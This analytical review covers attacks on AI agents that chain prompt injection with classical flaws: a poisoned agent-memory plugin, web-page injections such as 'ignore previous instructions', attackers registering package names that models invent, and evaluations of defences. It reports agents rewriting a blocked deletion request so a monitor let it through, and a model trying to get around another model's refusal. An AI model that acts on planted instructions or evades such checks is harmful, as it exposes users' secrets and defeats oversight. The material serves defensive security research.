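On 23 September 2026, malicious versions of two packages from the company MemTensor appeared on npm and on PyPI, npm's equivalent for Python. Both packages belong to MemOS, which gives agents a long-term memory, and the npm package is a plugin for OpenClaw. That morning, Zanki (2026) reported for Socket, in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, that both packages installed programs that steal developers' secrets. The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) identifies the malware as sckit.

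*首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report based on foreign coverage, gives the fullest description of how the stealer ran. The stealer started when OpenClaw started, and again whenever the plugin retrieved something from memory. It didn't run during installation, where many scanners look for malware. On each retrieval, the plugin also passed the stealer the text of the user's current prompt. Prompts often contain private material that a search for passwords would miss, such as customer records or unreleased code.

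The attack is not a hybrid. The plugin was ordinary software that the attacker had altered, and it started the stealer whether or not a model followed any instruction. The attacker sought to steal prompts and did not use them to carry out the attack. Even on a computer with no language model, the Python package would have run the stealer when another program loaded it.

Accounts differ on how the attacker got in. 林 reports that the malicious code came through a maintainer's GitHub account. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the Hacker News article, says that the attacker obtained publishing tokens through MemTensor's release pipelines. Both could be true, since someone who can change a project's code can often extract secrets from its release pipeline.

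The headline on 林's report calls the attack a worm, although 林 notes that nobody had observed it infecting other projects. The stealer contained functions for publishing infected packages with stolen tokens, so its author probably designed it to spread as a worm.

### Why attackers often leave the model out

Miasma's author used a direct command wherever the tool allowed one, probably because commands are more reliable than planted instructions. A start-up command runs every time the developer opens a trusted project, whereas Claude Code followed planted instruction files only about half the time in Forever's tests. Fogel also considers the command itself the dependable part of an attack on Claude Code. The command's output goes into Claude Code's prompt, so an attacker could use it to inject instructions, but Claude may recognise text that imitates a system message and report it to the user.

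Prompt injection becomes worthwhile when an attacker has no direct way to run code. Miasma's author could already change a project's files with stolen tokens, but the person who attacked Cline could only write an issue title from a new GitHub account, which Claude turned into a running program. Hybrid attacks should therefore be most common where an agent reads text from strangers and has access they lack, such as in build pipelines and customer support.

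The same person's attack on New Relic fits this explanation. The attacker needed a model to attack Cline but not New Relic, where an ordinary job ran a command hidden in a branch name. If agents in build pipelines lose their access to the command line, as Cline's and OpenAI's have, such attackers will probably go back to looking for carelessly written scripts.

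## Counts of cases and scans for exposure

The theft from Cline and the instruction file planted in a Downloads folder are single incidents, so they are weak evidence of how common hybrid attacks are. The available counts measure related things: published demonstrations, hostile text on web pages, and unclaimed names that an attacker could register in the hope that an agent will request them.

### Thirty-six published cases

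Brodt and colleagues collected 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and recorded which of their seven promptware stages each one reached. At least 21 reached four or more stages according to their abstract, but at least 15 according to their introduction. Their summary table and a recount from their main table both give 22.

| Period | Cases | Four or more stages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
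| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 2025 and January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 71% |
| Total | 36 | 22 | 61% |

The 15 in the introduction matches the last period alone, so it probably covers only those cases. The rise since 2024 is small given how few cases there are. If two more of the twelve attacks from 2024 had reached a fourth stage, that year would have had the higher share.

The total also depends on what counts as persistence. If retrieval-dependent persistence, in which stored text takes effect only when a search returns it, doesn't count, five of the 22 cases drop to three stages and the total falls to 17. Some of the growth may also come from changes in the products rather than in the attackers, because attacks couldn't persist in an assistant's memory before assistants had memory features.

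Brodt and colleagues call their cases "prominent" and don't present them as a representative sample. Johann Rehberger, who found the DeepSeek and Copilot flaws, is responsible for 12 of the 36 cases, and Ben Nassi, an author of the kill-chain paper, co-wrote three more. Their interests therefore shape a large part of the dataset. All three of Nassi's cases reach five stages, which need not be bias, since a researcher who thinks of attacks in stages will tend to build attacks with many of them.

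Most entries are researchers' demonstrations. The clearest exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, someone persuaded it to transfer about $47,000. The dataset ends before the unauthorised Cline release of February 2026.

An attack with more stages is not more likely to be a hybrid. Four of the cases below clearly pass the two-question test, and four clearly fail it.

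| Case | Stages | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek account takeover | 3 | Pass | The chat page ran a script from the model's answer |
| GitHub Copilot | 4 | Pass | The assistant could change its own security settings |
| ForcedLeak, against Salesforce's Agentforce | 4 | Pass | A trusted web domain had expired, so an attacker could buy it for $5 and receive customer records there |
| AgentHopper | 5 | Pass | The worm needed a flaw in each coding assistant |
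| Text hidden in an image, against GPT-4V | 2 | Fail | The text only changed the model's response |
| ArtPrompt | 3 | Fail | Words drawn in symbols got past the model's safety training, with no software flaw |
| Freysa | 3 | Fail | The agent used its ordinary power to transfer money |
| Invitation Is All You Need | 5 | Fail | A calendar invitation misused the permissions Google Assistant already had |

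The attack on DeepSeek's page, which had a serious software flaw, has as many stages as a jailbreak. The calendar attack has two more stages than the DeepSeek attack, although it uses no classical exploit.

Six other cases pass only under the looser rule for techniques that exploit no fixable flaw. Morris II and Prompt Infection rely on copying themselves to spread. In one attack on Claude's computer-use feature and another on the coding agent Devin, the injection got the agent to run ordinary malware that gave the attacker remote control. ChatGPT ZombAI and Reprompt used a command channel made of prompts. If all six count, the number of passes rises from four to ten. The remaining cases need closer examination than a one-line table entry allows.

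### Hostile text on the open web

Scanning web pages avoids relying on what researchers choose to publish. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, separate websites). It found 27,860 matches for 3,963 phrases, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions". A partly manual review removed tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses, leaving 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million.

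The team added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the collection to 15,387. It found these by searching for the same kind of phrase, so they help to describe injections but not to estimate how common injections are.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% |
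| Protect personal information or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 20.1% |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17.1% |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% |
| Run a destructive command (also counted under disruption) | 157 | 1.0% |
| Steal data | 13 | 0.1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an injection can have several purposes. The harmful share depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Khodayari and colleagues classify all disruption as offensive, including the most common injection, a request for random numbers. If only destructive commands and data theft count, the share is about 1.1%.

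The 157 destructive commands come closest to hybrid attacks. Some tell the model to delete a database or a computer's files, which would work only if the agent had far too much access, but would require no other flaw. At least one asks the model to include database syntax word for word in its answer. That could do damage only if another program passed the answer unchecked to a database, so it is an attempt at the same kind of hybrid attack as the one on the shop. The people who wrote these injections probably had little idea which systems would read them.

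Few of the injections worked in tests. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injected text up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. The models were only summarising, so the trials didn't measure damage such as a deleted database. They also didn't measure how often a complete hybrid attack would succeed, since that would require a vulnerable program behind the model as well.

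The search method affects what the team could find. The team reports that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but many of its search phrases were commands to do that. The search would have missed a polite request to use an unusual order number, or the request in OpenAI's example email for the assistant to quote the email in full. Skilled attackers have reason to avoid the best-known phrases, so the scan probably undercounts them more than pranksters.

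It is also hard to tell from a finished page how the injected text got there. Khodayari and colleagues attribute about 81% of the Common Crawl injections to the websites' own operators, often because the text is in technical headers that visitors never see, but an intruder who broke into a site could put text there too. Some of these injections could therefore be the second half of a hybrid attack that began with a classical exploit. This is unlikely for most of them, because many are copyright notices or requests for nonsense.

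### What security companies found

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team, examines injections that the company had detected on websites and describes 12 cases. Of all the injections in its data, 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get harmful content past an AI moderator.

The report gives no total, so 14.2% could mean a handful of pages or thousands. It is far higher than the 1% that Khodayari and colleagues found for destructive commands. But one sample comes from a security company's detections and the other mostly from a general archive, and the two teams defined their categories separately.

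Unit 42 rates severity by what an injection's author seemed to want, because it has little information about which injections worked. A hidden comment telling a model to delete its database is therefore "critical", even if no agent that could delete anything ever reads the page. In another critical case, the author seemed to be trying to stop AI systems from collecting the site's content. The comment included commands to erase the computer's files and to overload the computer.

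The most plausible crime in the report is a fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advertisement, using techniques such as invisible text, several languages and encoded instructions. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling a working ad checker. Even a successful attack here would have been prompt injection alone, because the attacker only needed the advertisement to be approved.

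Google also searched Common Crawl, which adds two to three billion pages each month. According to its *AI threats in the wild* (2026), the company searched for common phrases, used its Gemini model to assess whether the text belonged on the page, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to influence search results, requests for AI systems to stay away, and a few attempts at theft or destruction. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments by individual website owners. Google did not find significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

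The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which covers this scan and a report from the security company Forcepoint in the same week, describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps, but the rate is still only eight pages in a million.

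All these searches concentrate on web pages, but the best-documented attacks used other routes. A monthly crawl would probably have missed the hostile issue on Cline's project, which was open for only about five minutes, and it doesn't cover private emails or chat messages. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips pages that require a login. The scans therefore give a fair idea of what an agent will meet while browsing at random, but they are a poor guide to attacks aimed at a particular company.

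### Criminals' tools and AI-assisted attacks

Criminals may soon become better at writing injections. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents with these attacks. Developing such tools is evidence of interest but does not count as an attack. If a tool only produces hostile text, a hybrid attack would still need a classical exploit or malware.

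Official reports of a rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026 describe attackers using agents as their own tools, which involves no prompt injection, so they don't help with this count. An attacker could use an agent to prepare a hybrid attack, but a model on the target's side would also have to follow the attacker's text, and a rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't show how often that happens.

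### Dead names in installation guides

Some researchers count openings that an attacker could use rather than look for attacks. For example, security researchers at Pandex examined llms.txt files, which websites publish to help AI agents navigate them. A software company's file often explains how to install its product.

*Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026) reports that Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 faulty references to software packages, an average of one for every 36 files. Some packages no longer existed or had moved, and others had never existed under the name given. Some files also pointed to expired web domains. Anyone could register an abandoned name and decide what an agent following the guide would receive.

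Pandex registered some of the names itself and published packages that reported back when someone ran them. The first report arrived within four minutes, though it may have come from a security scanner, as some of the Cline downloads probably did. According to Tom's Hardware, the code ran on agents belonging to Fortune 500 companies. Pandex also found one case in which somebody had already used the trick with real malware.

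This is classical name-squatting, in which an attacker registers a name that people expect to belong to someone else. It involves no prompt injection. The website's owner wrote the installation instruction in good faith, the agent follows it as intended, and the attacker supplies only the package. A person who copied the same command from the guide would install the same malware. The agent installs it quickly and does not notice that the name looks wrong.

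The attack would become a hybrid if the attacker also used the abandoned name to deliver instructions. For example, an attacker could register an expired domain that once hosted a product's manual and publish a new manual that tells agents to run a malicious program. The attack would then need both the expired domain and a model that followed the instructions.

### Names that models invent

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, study a version that does combine the two parts. They call it HalluSquatting because the attacker registers names that language models hallucinate, or make up.

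A developer may ask a coding assistant to download a project called librepods from GitHub without naming the project's owner. GitHub needs both names, and a model that lacks the owner's name often fills in "librepods" for that too. An attacker can discover this in advance by testing the same request on several models, then register the invented owner's name and create a project there with hostile instructions in its files. An assistant that fills in the same name downloads the attacker's project, reads the instructions and may carry them out.

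The researchers asked six models for the download commands of ten projects created in 2025 and five created between 2013 and 2018. The models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of requests for the newer projects and 0.9% of requests for the older ones, probably because the newer ones were missing from most of their training data. Later models' training data will include these projects, but those models may make the same mistake with newer ones.

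The 92.4% figure overstates the opportunity for an attacker, because many wrong answers named an existing owner and others contained a placeholder such as "username". Only 27% of the answers for newer projects gave an owner name that an attacker could register directly.

Coding assistants can also look up the correct address. In an experiment with the command-line version of Cursor, the assistant produced the correct address in 93.4% of runs where it searched the web first. Without a search, it was wrong 99.1% of the time. It skipped the search in about a third of runs, and whether it searched depended on the model and the wording of the request.

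Spira and colleagues then tested the whole chain. They registered the invented owner name for librepods, added harmless imitations of malicious instructions, and made 20 attempts against each assistant.

| Coding assistant | Downloaded the false project | Complete attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 30% |
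| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 25% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 20% |

These figures are for attacks that ran a program on the developer's computer. Copilot Chat usually avoided the false project but ran the program every time it downloaded the project. Cursor CLI nearly always downloaded the project but then usually didn't run the program. With 20 attempts, a measured rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 49%.

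The researchers had chosen a favourable target. In preliminary tests, the invented librepods address accounted for more than half of the models' answers on average. For Kronos, one of the ten newer projects, the most promising name would have matched only 9% of the wrong answers. An attacker who registered several names would still do much worse with some projects than with others.

The chain passes the two-question test. Name-squatting puts the attacker's files on the computer, but downloading them doesn't run them, so the attack fails if the model ignores the instructions inside. It also fails if nobody can claim the invented name or if the assistant first checks who owns it. The hallucination is a model error rather than an injection, because the model hasn't yet read anything the attacker wrote.

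Some files contained commands addressed openly to AI agents, which is plainly prompt injection. Others contained an ordinary-looking guide that recommended running a set-up check, and the check was the imitation malware. This second kind is less clearly prompt injection, because some assistants read the guide only after the user asked a follow-up question, such as how to run the project. An assistant that then follows the guide is doing roughly what the user asked, so the attack looks more like a traditional trojan, a harmful program disguised as a useful one.

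Skills for OpenClaw, the agent with a marketplace that criminals had already abused, seem to be easier targets. In 40 requests to install "skill vetter", the marketplace's second most downloaded skill, four models never chose the right one. In 38 of the requests, they tried to install "vetter", a name nobody had registered, so anyone who registered it would have caught those requests. In complete tests against OpenClaw and two related assistants, 40% to 100% of the ten attempts to run a program succeeded for each combination of assistant and model.

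*Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) finds that agents sometimes recommend non-existent skills and that different models often invent the same names. In an experiment with seven configurations, an attacker who registered the 500 most useful names would have covered 57% of these recommendations. The researchers published a harmless skill under one invented name, and Claude Code recommended, found and installed it in an isolated test. This demonstrates only the name squatting, and an attacker would still have to add malware or instructions that the agent would follow.

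These percentages don't measure the share of users at risk. The tests of librepods and "skill vetter" used requests that already led the model towards a wrong name, and many people paste a full address instead of giving a name. To estimate the number of likely victims, researchers would need to know how often people ask for new projects by name alone, which assistants they use, and how many of the invented names attackers have already registered. GitHub and the skill marketplace could check that last number by comparing new registrations with the names that models tend to invent.

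## Tests of defences against chained attacks

An attack chain fails if any step it depends on fails. A coding assistant that looks up a project's real address never downloads the squatter's copy, so it doesn't have to resist the instructions inside. The best place to break a chain is therefore the step defenders can block most reliably, even if it comes late. In the shop, that means repairing the faulty lookup tool with a parameterised query.

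When defenders can't reliably block any single step of an attack, they combine partial defences. Suppose the shop keeps its faulty lookup tool and relies on a filter that catches 90% of hostile emails, an assistant that ignores 90% of the hostile text it reads, and an employee who stops 90% of the bad replies. If the three fail independently, a hostile email succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

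| How the barriers fail | Success per email | At least one success in 100 emails |
|---|---|---|
| All three fail independently | 0.1% | 10% |
| The filter and the assistant miss exactly the same emails | 1% | 63% |
| The attacker finds wording that always defeats both the filter and the assistant | 10% | More than 99.9% |

If the filter and the assistant are both language models, they may well fail together, since the same wording can mislead both. If they miss the same emails, the shop effectively has two barriers instead of three. An attacker who finds wording that always works on both has only the employee left to get past, and succeeds a hundred times as often as predicted by the calculation that assumes the barriers fail independently.

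### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. For example, a program might put a special character between the words of an incoming email and tell the model never to obey text marked this way. This is meant to stop a chained attack at the step where the model follows the attacker. Brodt and colleagues rate this kind of defence as cheap to install and maintain, but point out that it relies on the model's learned behaviour and doesn't isolate the untrusted text.

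Spotlighting did badly once attackers could adapt to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 test in which Milad Nasr and colleagues designed new attacks around each of twelve published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and more than 95% of the time against spotlighting. Most of the twelve had shown attack success rates near zero in earlier tests, but those tests were much easier because they used a fixed set of attacks written before the defence existed.

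### Training models to resist

Developers also train models on hostile text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, reports a 99.79% success rate in resisting indirect injections, up from 96.23%. That result comes from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also uses in training, so it may overstate the model's resistance. The security company Gray Swan ran an outside test with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, an attacker had an 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

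Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, reports 1.0% for 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of attacks. The two companies may not have had equivalent safeguards switched on, so the gap between 8.5% and 1.0% isn't a clean comparison of the models. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security, and it publishes harder tests as well. (These are not figures for its newest model, which it announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

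The harder tests compared Fable 5.1 with and without extra protection. In the coding and computer-use tests, the protection was a set of probes that check tool-call results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, unprotected | Successful attempts, protected | Scenarios broken at least once, unprotected | Scenarios broken at least once, protected |
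|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

The stronger coding attacker is an automated tool that had trained on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely have either advantage. The probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they made almost no difference to the number of scenarios the attacker could eventually break. The average success rate per attempt can therefore make a defence look more protective than it is against an attacker who can keep trying.

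The same test also gives evidence on whether barriers fail independently. For Claude Opus 5, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%, a fall of four-fifths. The same proportional fall for Claude Sonnet 5, which resists injection better, would have taken its rate from 19.47% to about 4%, but the measured rate was 15.76%. Most of the attacks that worked on Sonnet 5 apparently got past the probes too, so multiplying the two barriers' failure rates would have underestimated the attacker's success rate by a factor of four.

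One of Anthropic's safeguards also weakened another. A classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.1. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, the classifier sent about 64% of requests to the older model. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. This doesn't prove Fable 5.1 would have resisted the other attacks, because the classifier had removed the requests that looked most like hacking. On Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, the older model did no worse than the new one, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the problem.

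The perfect score in web browsing is encouraging, but the test used only attacks that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Nobody had optimised them against the combined protection.

Results also depend heavily on the agent's task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, one attempt in six succeeded, and the attacker succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Seven months later, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable when coding than when operating a graphical interface. A web browsing score is therefore not a reliable basis for choosing a model for a company's build pipeline.

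### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, aims to protect an agent without relying on the model to recognise hostile text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the program needs, so hostile text can change a value but can't add a step to the program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It tags each value with its source and who may see it, and checks these tags before every tool call.

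This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. McHugh and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the material a tool-using agent reads, while an undefended system solved 84%. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens, as Narisetty and colleagues note, and developers have to rebuild their agent around it.

CaMeL also leaves side channels open, as its designers demonstrated. A side channel reveals information through a system's behaviour, without sending it directly. For example, a program might fetch a web page only if a private email contains the word "yes". The request contains nothing private, but whoever runs the page can tell whether the email contains the word by seeing whether a request arrives.

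The guarantee does not cover every part of a hybrid attack. In the shop, the plan would be to read the email, extract the order number, look it up and reply. An attacker could write query syntax in place of the order number, without adding a step. The tool-less model could extract that string, and the interpreter would pass it to the faulty lookup tool as planned. Brodt and colleagues describe the same limit in a simpler design that fixes the agent's plan in advance, where injected text can still influence the values that tools receive. CaMeL's tags might stop the reply if the database labelled each record with the customer allowed to see it, but the shop would have to build that labelling first.

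Several later systems enforce rules outside the model without following CaMeL's exact design. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted, and RTBAS checks similar labels before each tool call. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with what values, and FORGE checks proposed actions against a written policy. Both can be added to an existing agent without rewriting it. Progent's developers report that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%.

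Narisetty and colleagues worry that these systems have mostly faced fixed attacks, as spotlighting had before 2025. They tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and averaged the results of three runs. Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they wrote by hand to beat Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. An attack designed to beat a defence should succeed more often than one that ignores it, so the lower figure suggests that their attack was weak as well as that the defence held. They call the result one small data point and did not test stronger, automatically optimised attacks.

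All systems that label data also depend on the first label being right. They usually trust whatever the user types. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into the chat, the system trusts any hostile text in it as if the employee had written it.

### AGATE and the origin of data

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks whose steps each look harmless. In the paper's example, a maintenance guide includes an instruction for an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a DNS record, an entry in the internet's public address system. The value is really the server's password, and whoever controls the domain can read it there. Agents routinely read files and update DNS records, so checking either action alone would not reveal the attack.

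AGATE works in the harness, the software that passes a model's tool calls to the rest of the computer. It decides whether to allow each call by checking who authorised the action and where its data came from, without using a language model. Only the operator's settings or a genuine approval from the host program can authorise an action, so the words "the user has already agreed" in a document have no effect. An approval applies to one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses. To trace data, AGATE stores fingerprints of what the agent reads and looks for matches in what the agent tries to send.

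#### The 153 records

The evaluation draws on 153 records of attack chains that the researchers had actually run. These include attempts that the model refused.

| Records | Source |
|---|---|
| 76 | Incidents and studies, including 47 cases in which the agent received the attacker's instruction directly |
| 49 | Tests of different ways to present an attack, either openly or in routine wording |
| 28 | Later batches that widened the range of attacks |

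The researchers used the 153 records mainly to study what agents do without AGATE, and they don't report what share of them AGATE blocked. In the tests of how attacks were presented, agents carried out the attack in 12 of 46 runs when the text made its purpose plain and in 23 of 52 when it used routine wording. The two groups contained different attacks, so wording may not explain the whole difference, but a filter tuned to obvious hostility could miss the routinely worded attacks, which succeeded more often.

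#### What it blocked

The evidence about blocking comes from twelve scenarios involving business tools such as refunds and mailboxes. With 22 tools broadly permitted, AGATE refused 28 calls, five for lack of authority and 23 because of the data or files involved. With no tools permitted in advance, it refused 19 calls, 11 of them for lack of authority. One attack can produce several refused calls. The clearest success involved a forged note in the agent's memory that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools permitted in advance, AGATE refused the refund because it doesn't accept a note as approval.

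In an earlier comparison, agents made the targeted call in all twelve scenarios on OpenCode, where AGATE could only record what happened, and in two of twelve on DeepSeek Harness, where it could block calls. This difference may overstate AGATE's effect, because the instruction that brought the scenario's content into the agent's context reached only OpenCode. Some of the attacks on DeepSeek Harness may have failed before AGATE had anything to block.

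One of the two calls on DeepSeek Harness was a real bypass. AGATE blocked an agent's request to permanently delete emails because it matched untrusted text. The agent rewrote the request, which then no longer matched, and the simulated deletion went through. An agent may try to get around a block without an attacker asking it to. OpenAI tested how its models react, with no attacker involved, when a second model has refused one of their actions. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

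#### False alarms and blind spots

AGATE also interfered with harmless work. It refused eight calls across six of eleven ordinary file-processing tasks. Five refusals came from legitimate reuse of text, two from files that merely had matching names, and one from a rule that AGATE applied correctly but that didn't suit the task. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many of the six tasks failed as a result. An agent whose job is to copy figures between documents will keep triggering a defence that flags copying as suspicious.

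AGATE monitors tool calls but may miss their effects. In one OpenClaw run, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and no record of it appeared. Malware that waits before it acts could exploit the same gap. Translation or paraphrase can also break the link between text and its source. The design includes a step for decoding disguised text, but the researchers' results don't cover it.

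The shop's attack would be difficult for AGATE to block. The hostile order number comes from a customer's email, as does every genuine one. A rule that blocks order numbers from emails would stop the assistant from doing its job, and a rule that allows them would let the query syntax through. The hostile and genuine values differ in what the database does with them, and a record of their origin can't control that as a parameterised query can.

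### Ordinary controls and the Cline chain

Many of the most reliable controls predate language models. Sanitising a chatbot's answer before displaying it would have blocked the script on DeepSeek's page, and tighter database permissions stopped four of the seven attacks on the job-listings chatbot.

Neither control would have helped against the attack on Cline, which went from an issue title through a shared cache to a publishing token. Other ordinary controls would have blocked it at several points.

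| Control | Step it cuts | Would it have prevented the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Give the issue agent no access to a command line | Claude installs the attacker's package | Yes, if the attacker came in through the issue job |
| Have a person approve each command | Claude installs the attacker's package | Uncertain, because the package's address seemed to belong to Cline |
| Stop publishing jobs from loading a shared cache | The nightly job loads the poisoned files | Yes, if the attacker used the cache |
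| Limit the nightly job's token to test versions | The thief publishes a regular release | Yes, but the thief could still publish a test version |
| Accept releases only from the approved pipeline | The thief publishes by hand with a stolen token | Yes for this release, though not for an attacker who controls the pipeline |
| Revoke exposed tokens and check that they no longer work | The thief uses the token eight days after the attempted clean-up | Yes |

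Keeping the cache away from publishing jobs looks like the best trade-off, because it works however badly the model behaves, though it slows the nightly build. The advantage of the token controls is that a revoked token is useless however someone stole it, which matters because nobody has proved that the thief came in through the issue job. Limiting the nightly token would have taken more than a settings change, because Cline published its test and regular versions under the same npm package.

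Human approval is harder to judge because its effectiveness depends on what enforces it. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, with and without a policy telling them when to ask the user first. The policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The test measured carelessness more than resistance to attack. The policy is also an instruction to the model, so an injection that takes control of the model could tell it not to ask. Approval is a separate barrier only if other software withholds the action until a person agrees and the agent can't switch that software off. GitHub Copilot was once able to do so.

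Stronger controls tend to be harder to adopt and use. Brodt and colleagues review 21 kinds of defence and class only two as outright prevention. One handles untrusted text separately from instructions, for instance with a second model, and the other runs the agent's actions in a sandbox. They rate both as hard to install and restrictive to use, though these ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. Flaws in a sandbox can also undermine its protection, as the chain against Codex showed.

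### Injection alone, or both halves?

Most of these tests, including those of spotlighting, CaMeL, Progent and the 2026 models, measure only whether hostile text can redirect an agent. They don't compare the same attack with and without a classical flaw, so they can't show how much fixing the flaw would have helped. None of the 21 defences in the review by Brodt and colleagues is a parameterised query, a check on what a web page displays, or a separate cache for publishing jobs. The claim about web firewalls is also still untested.

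AGATE's scenarios come closer, since some copy the structure of recorded vulnerabilities, including the password hidden in a DNS record. But the business tools were harmless stand-ins that logged each request, so an exploit had no working database or payment system to break. The small tests on database chatbots and the TicketOracle website are still the best tests of both halves of a hybrid attack, because they used working applications.

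A fair benchmark would pair a real model with real software that has a known flaw. It would apply the two-question test by running each attack with and without the flaw, and with and without the hostile text. Some attacks should begin with the classical exploit, as in the example of the shop's altered refund policy.

Testers should count an attack as successful only if the damage happened, such as customer records leaving the organisation or an infected package reaching the registry. A suspicious tool call or a response in which the model agrees to help isn't enough. Testers should also keep monitoring after the agent has finished, so that they count delayed effects.

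Attackers in the benchmark should know which defences they face and have time to adapt. Testers should report results after one attempt and after many. The number of attempts matters especially when success rates are low. Even if attempts are independent, it takes about 300 failures in a row to show with 95% confidence that an attack works less than 1% of the time. Testers should also measure combined defences together, since the results for Sonnet 5 show that multiplying separate scores can be misleading.

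The benchmark also needs harmless tasks that resemble attacks, such as looking up an order whose number contains an apostrophe, and it should record whether the agent finished them. It should test the ordinary repair under the same conditions as the other defences, because a company considering buying a guard model for its mail assistant should know whether the model works better than spending an afternoon fixing the lookup tool.
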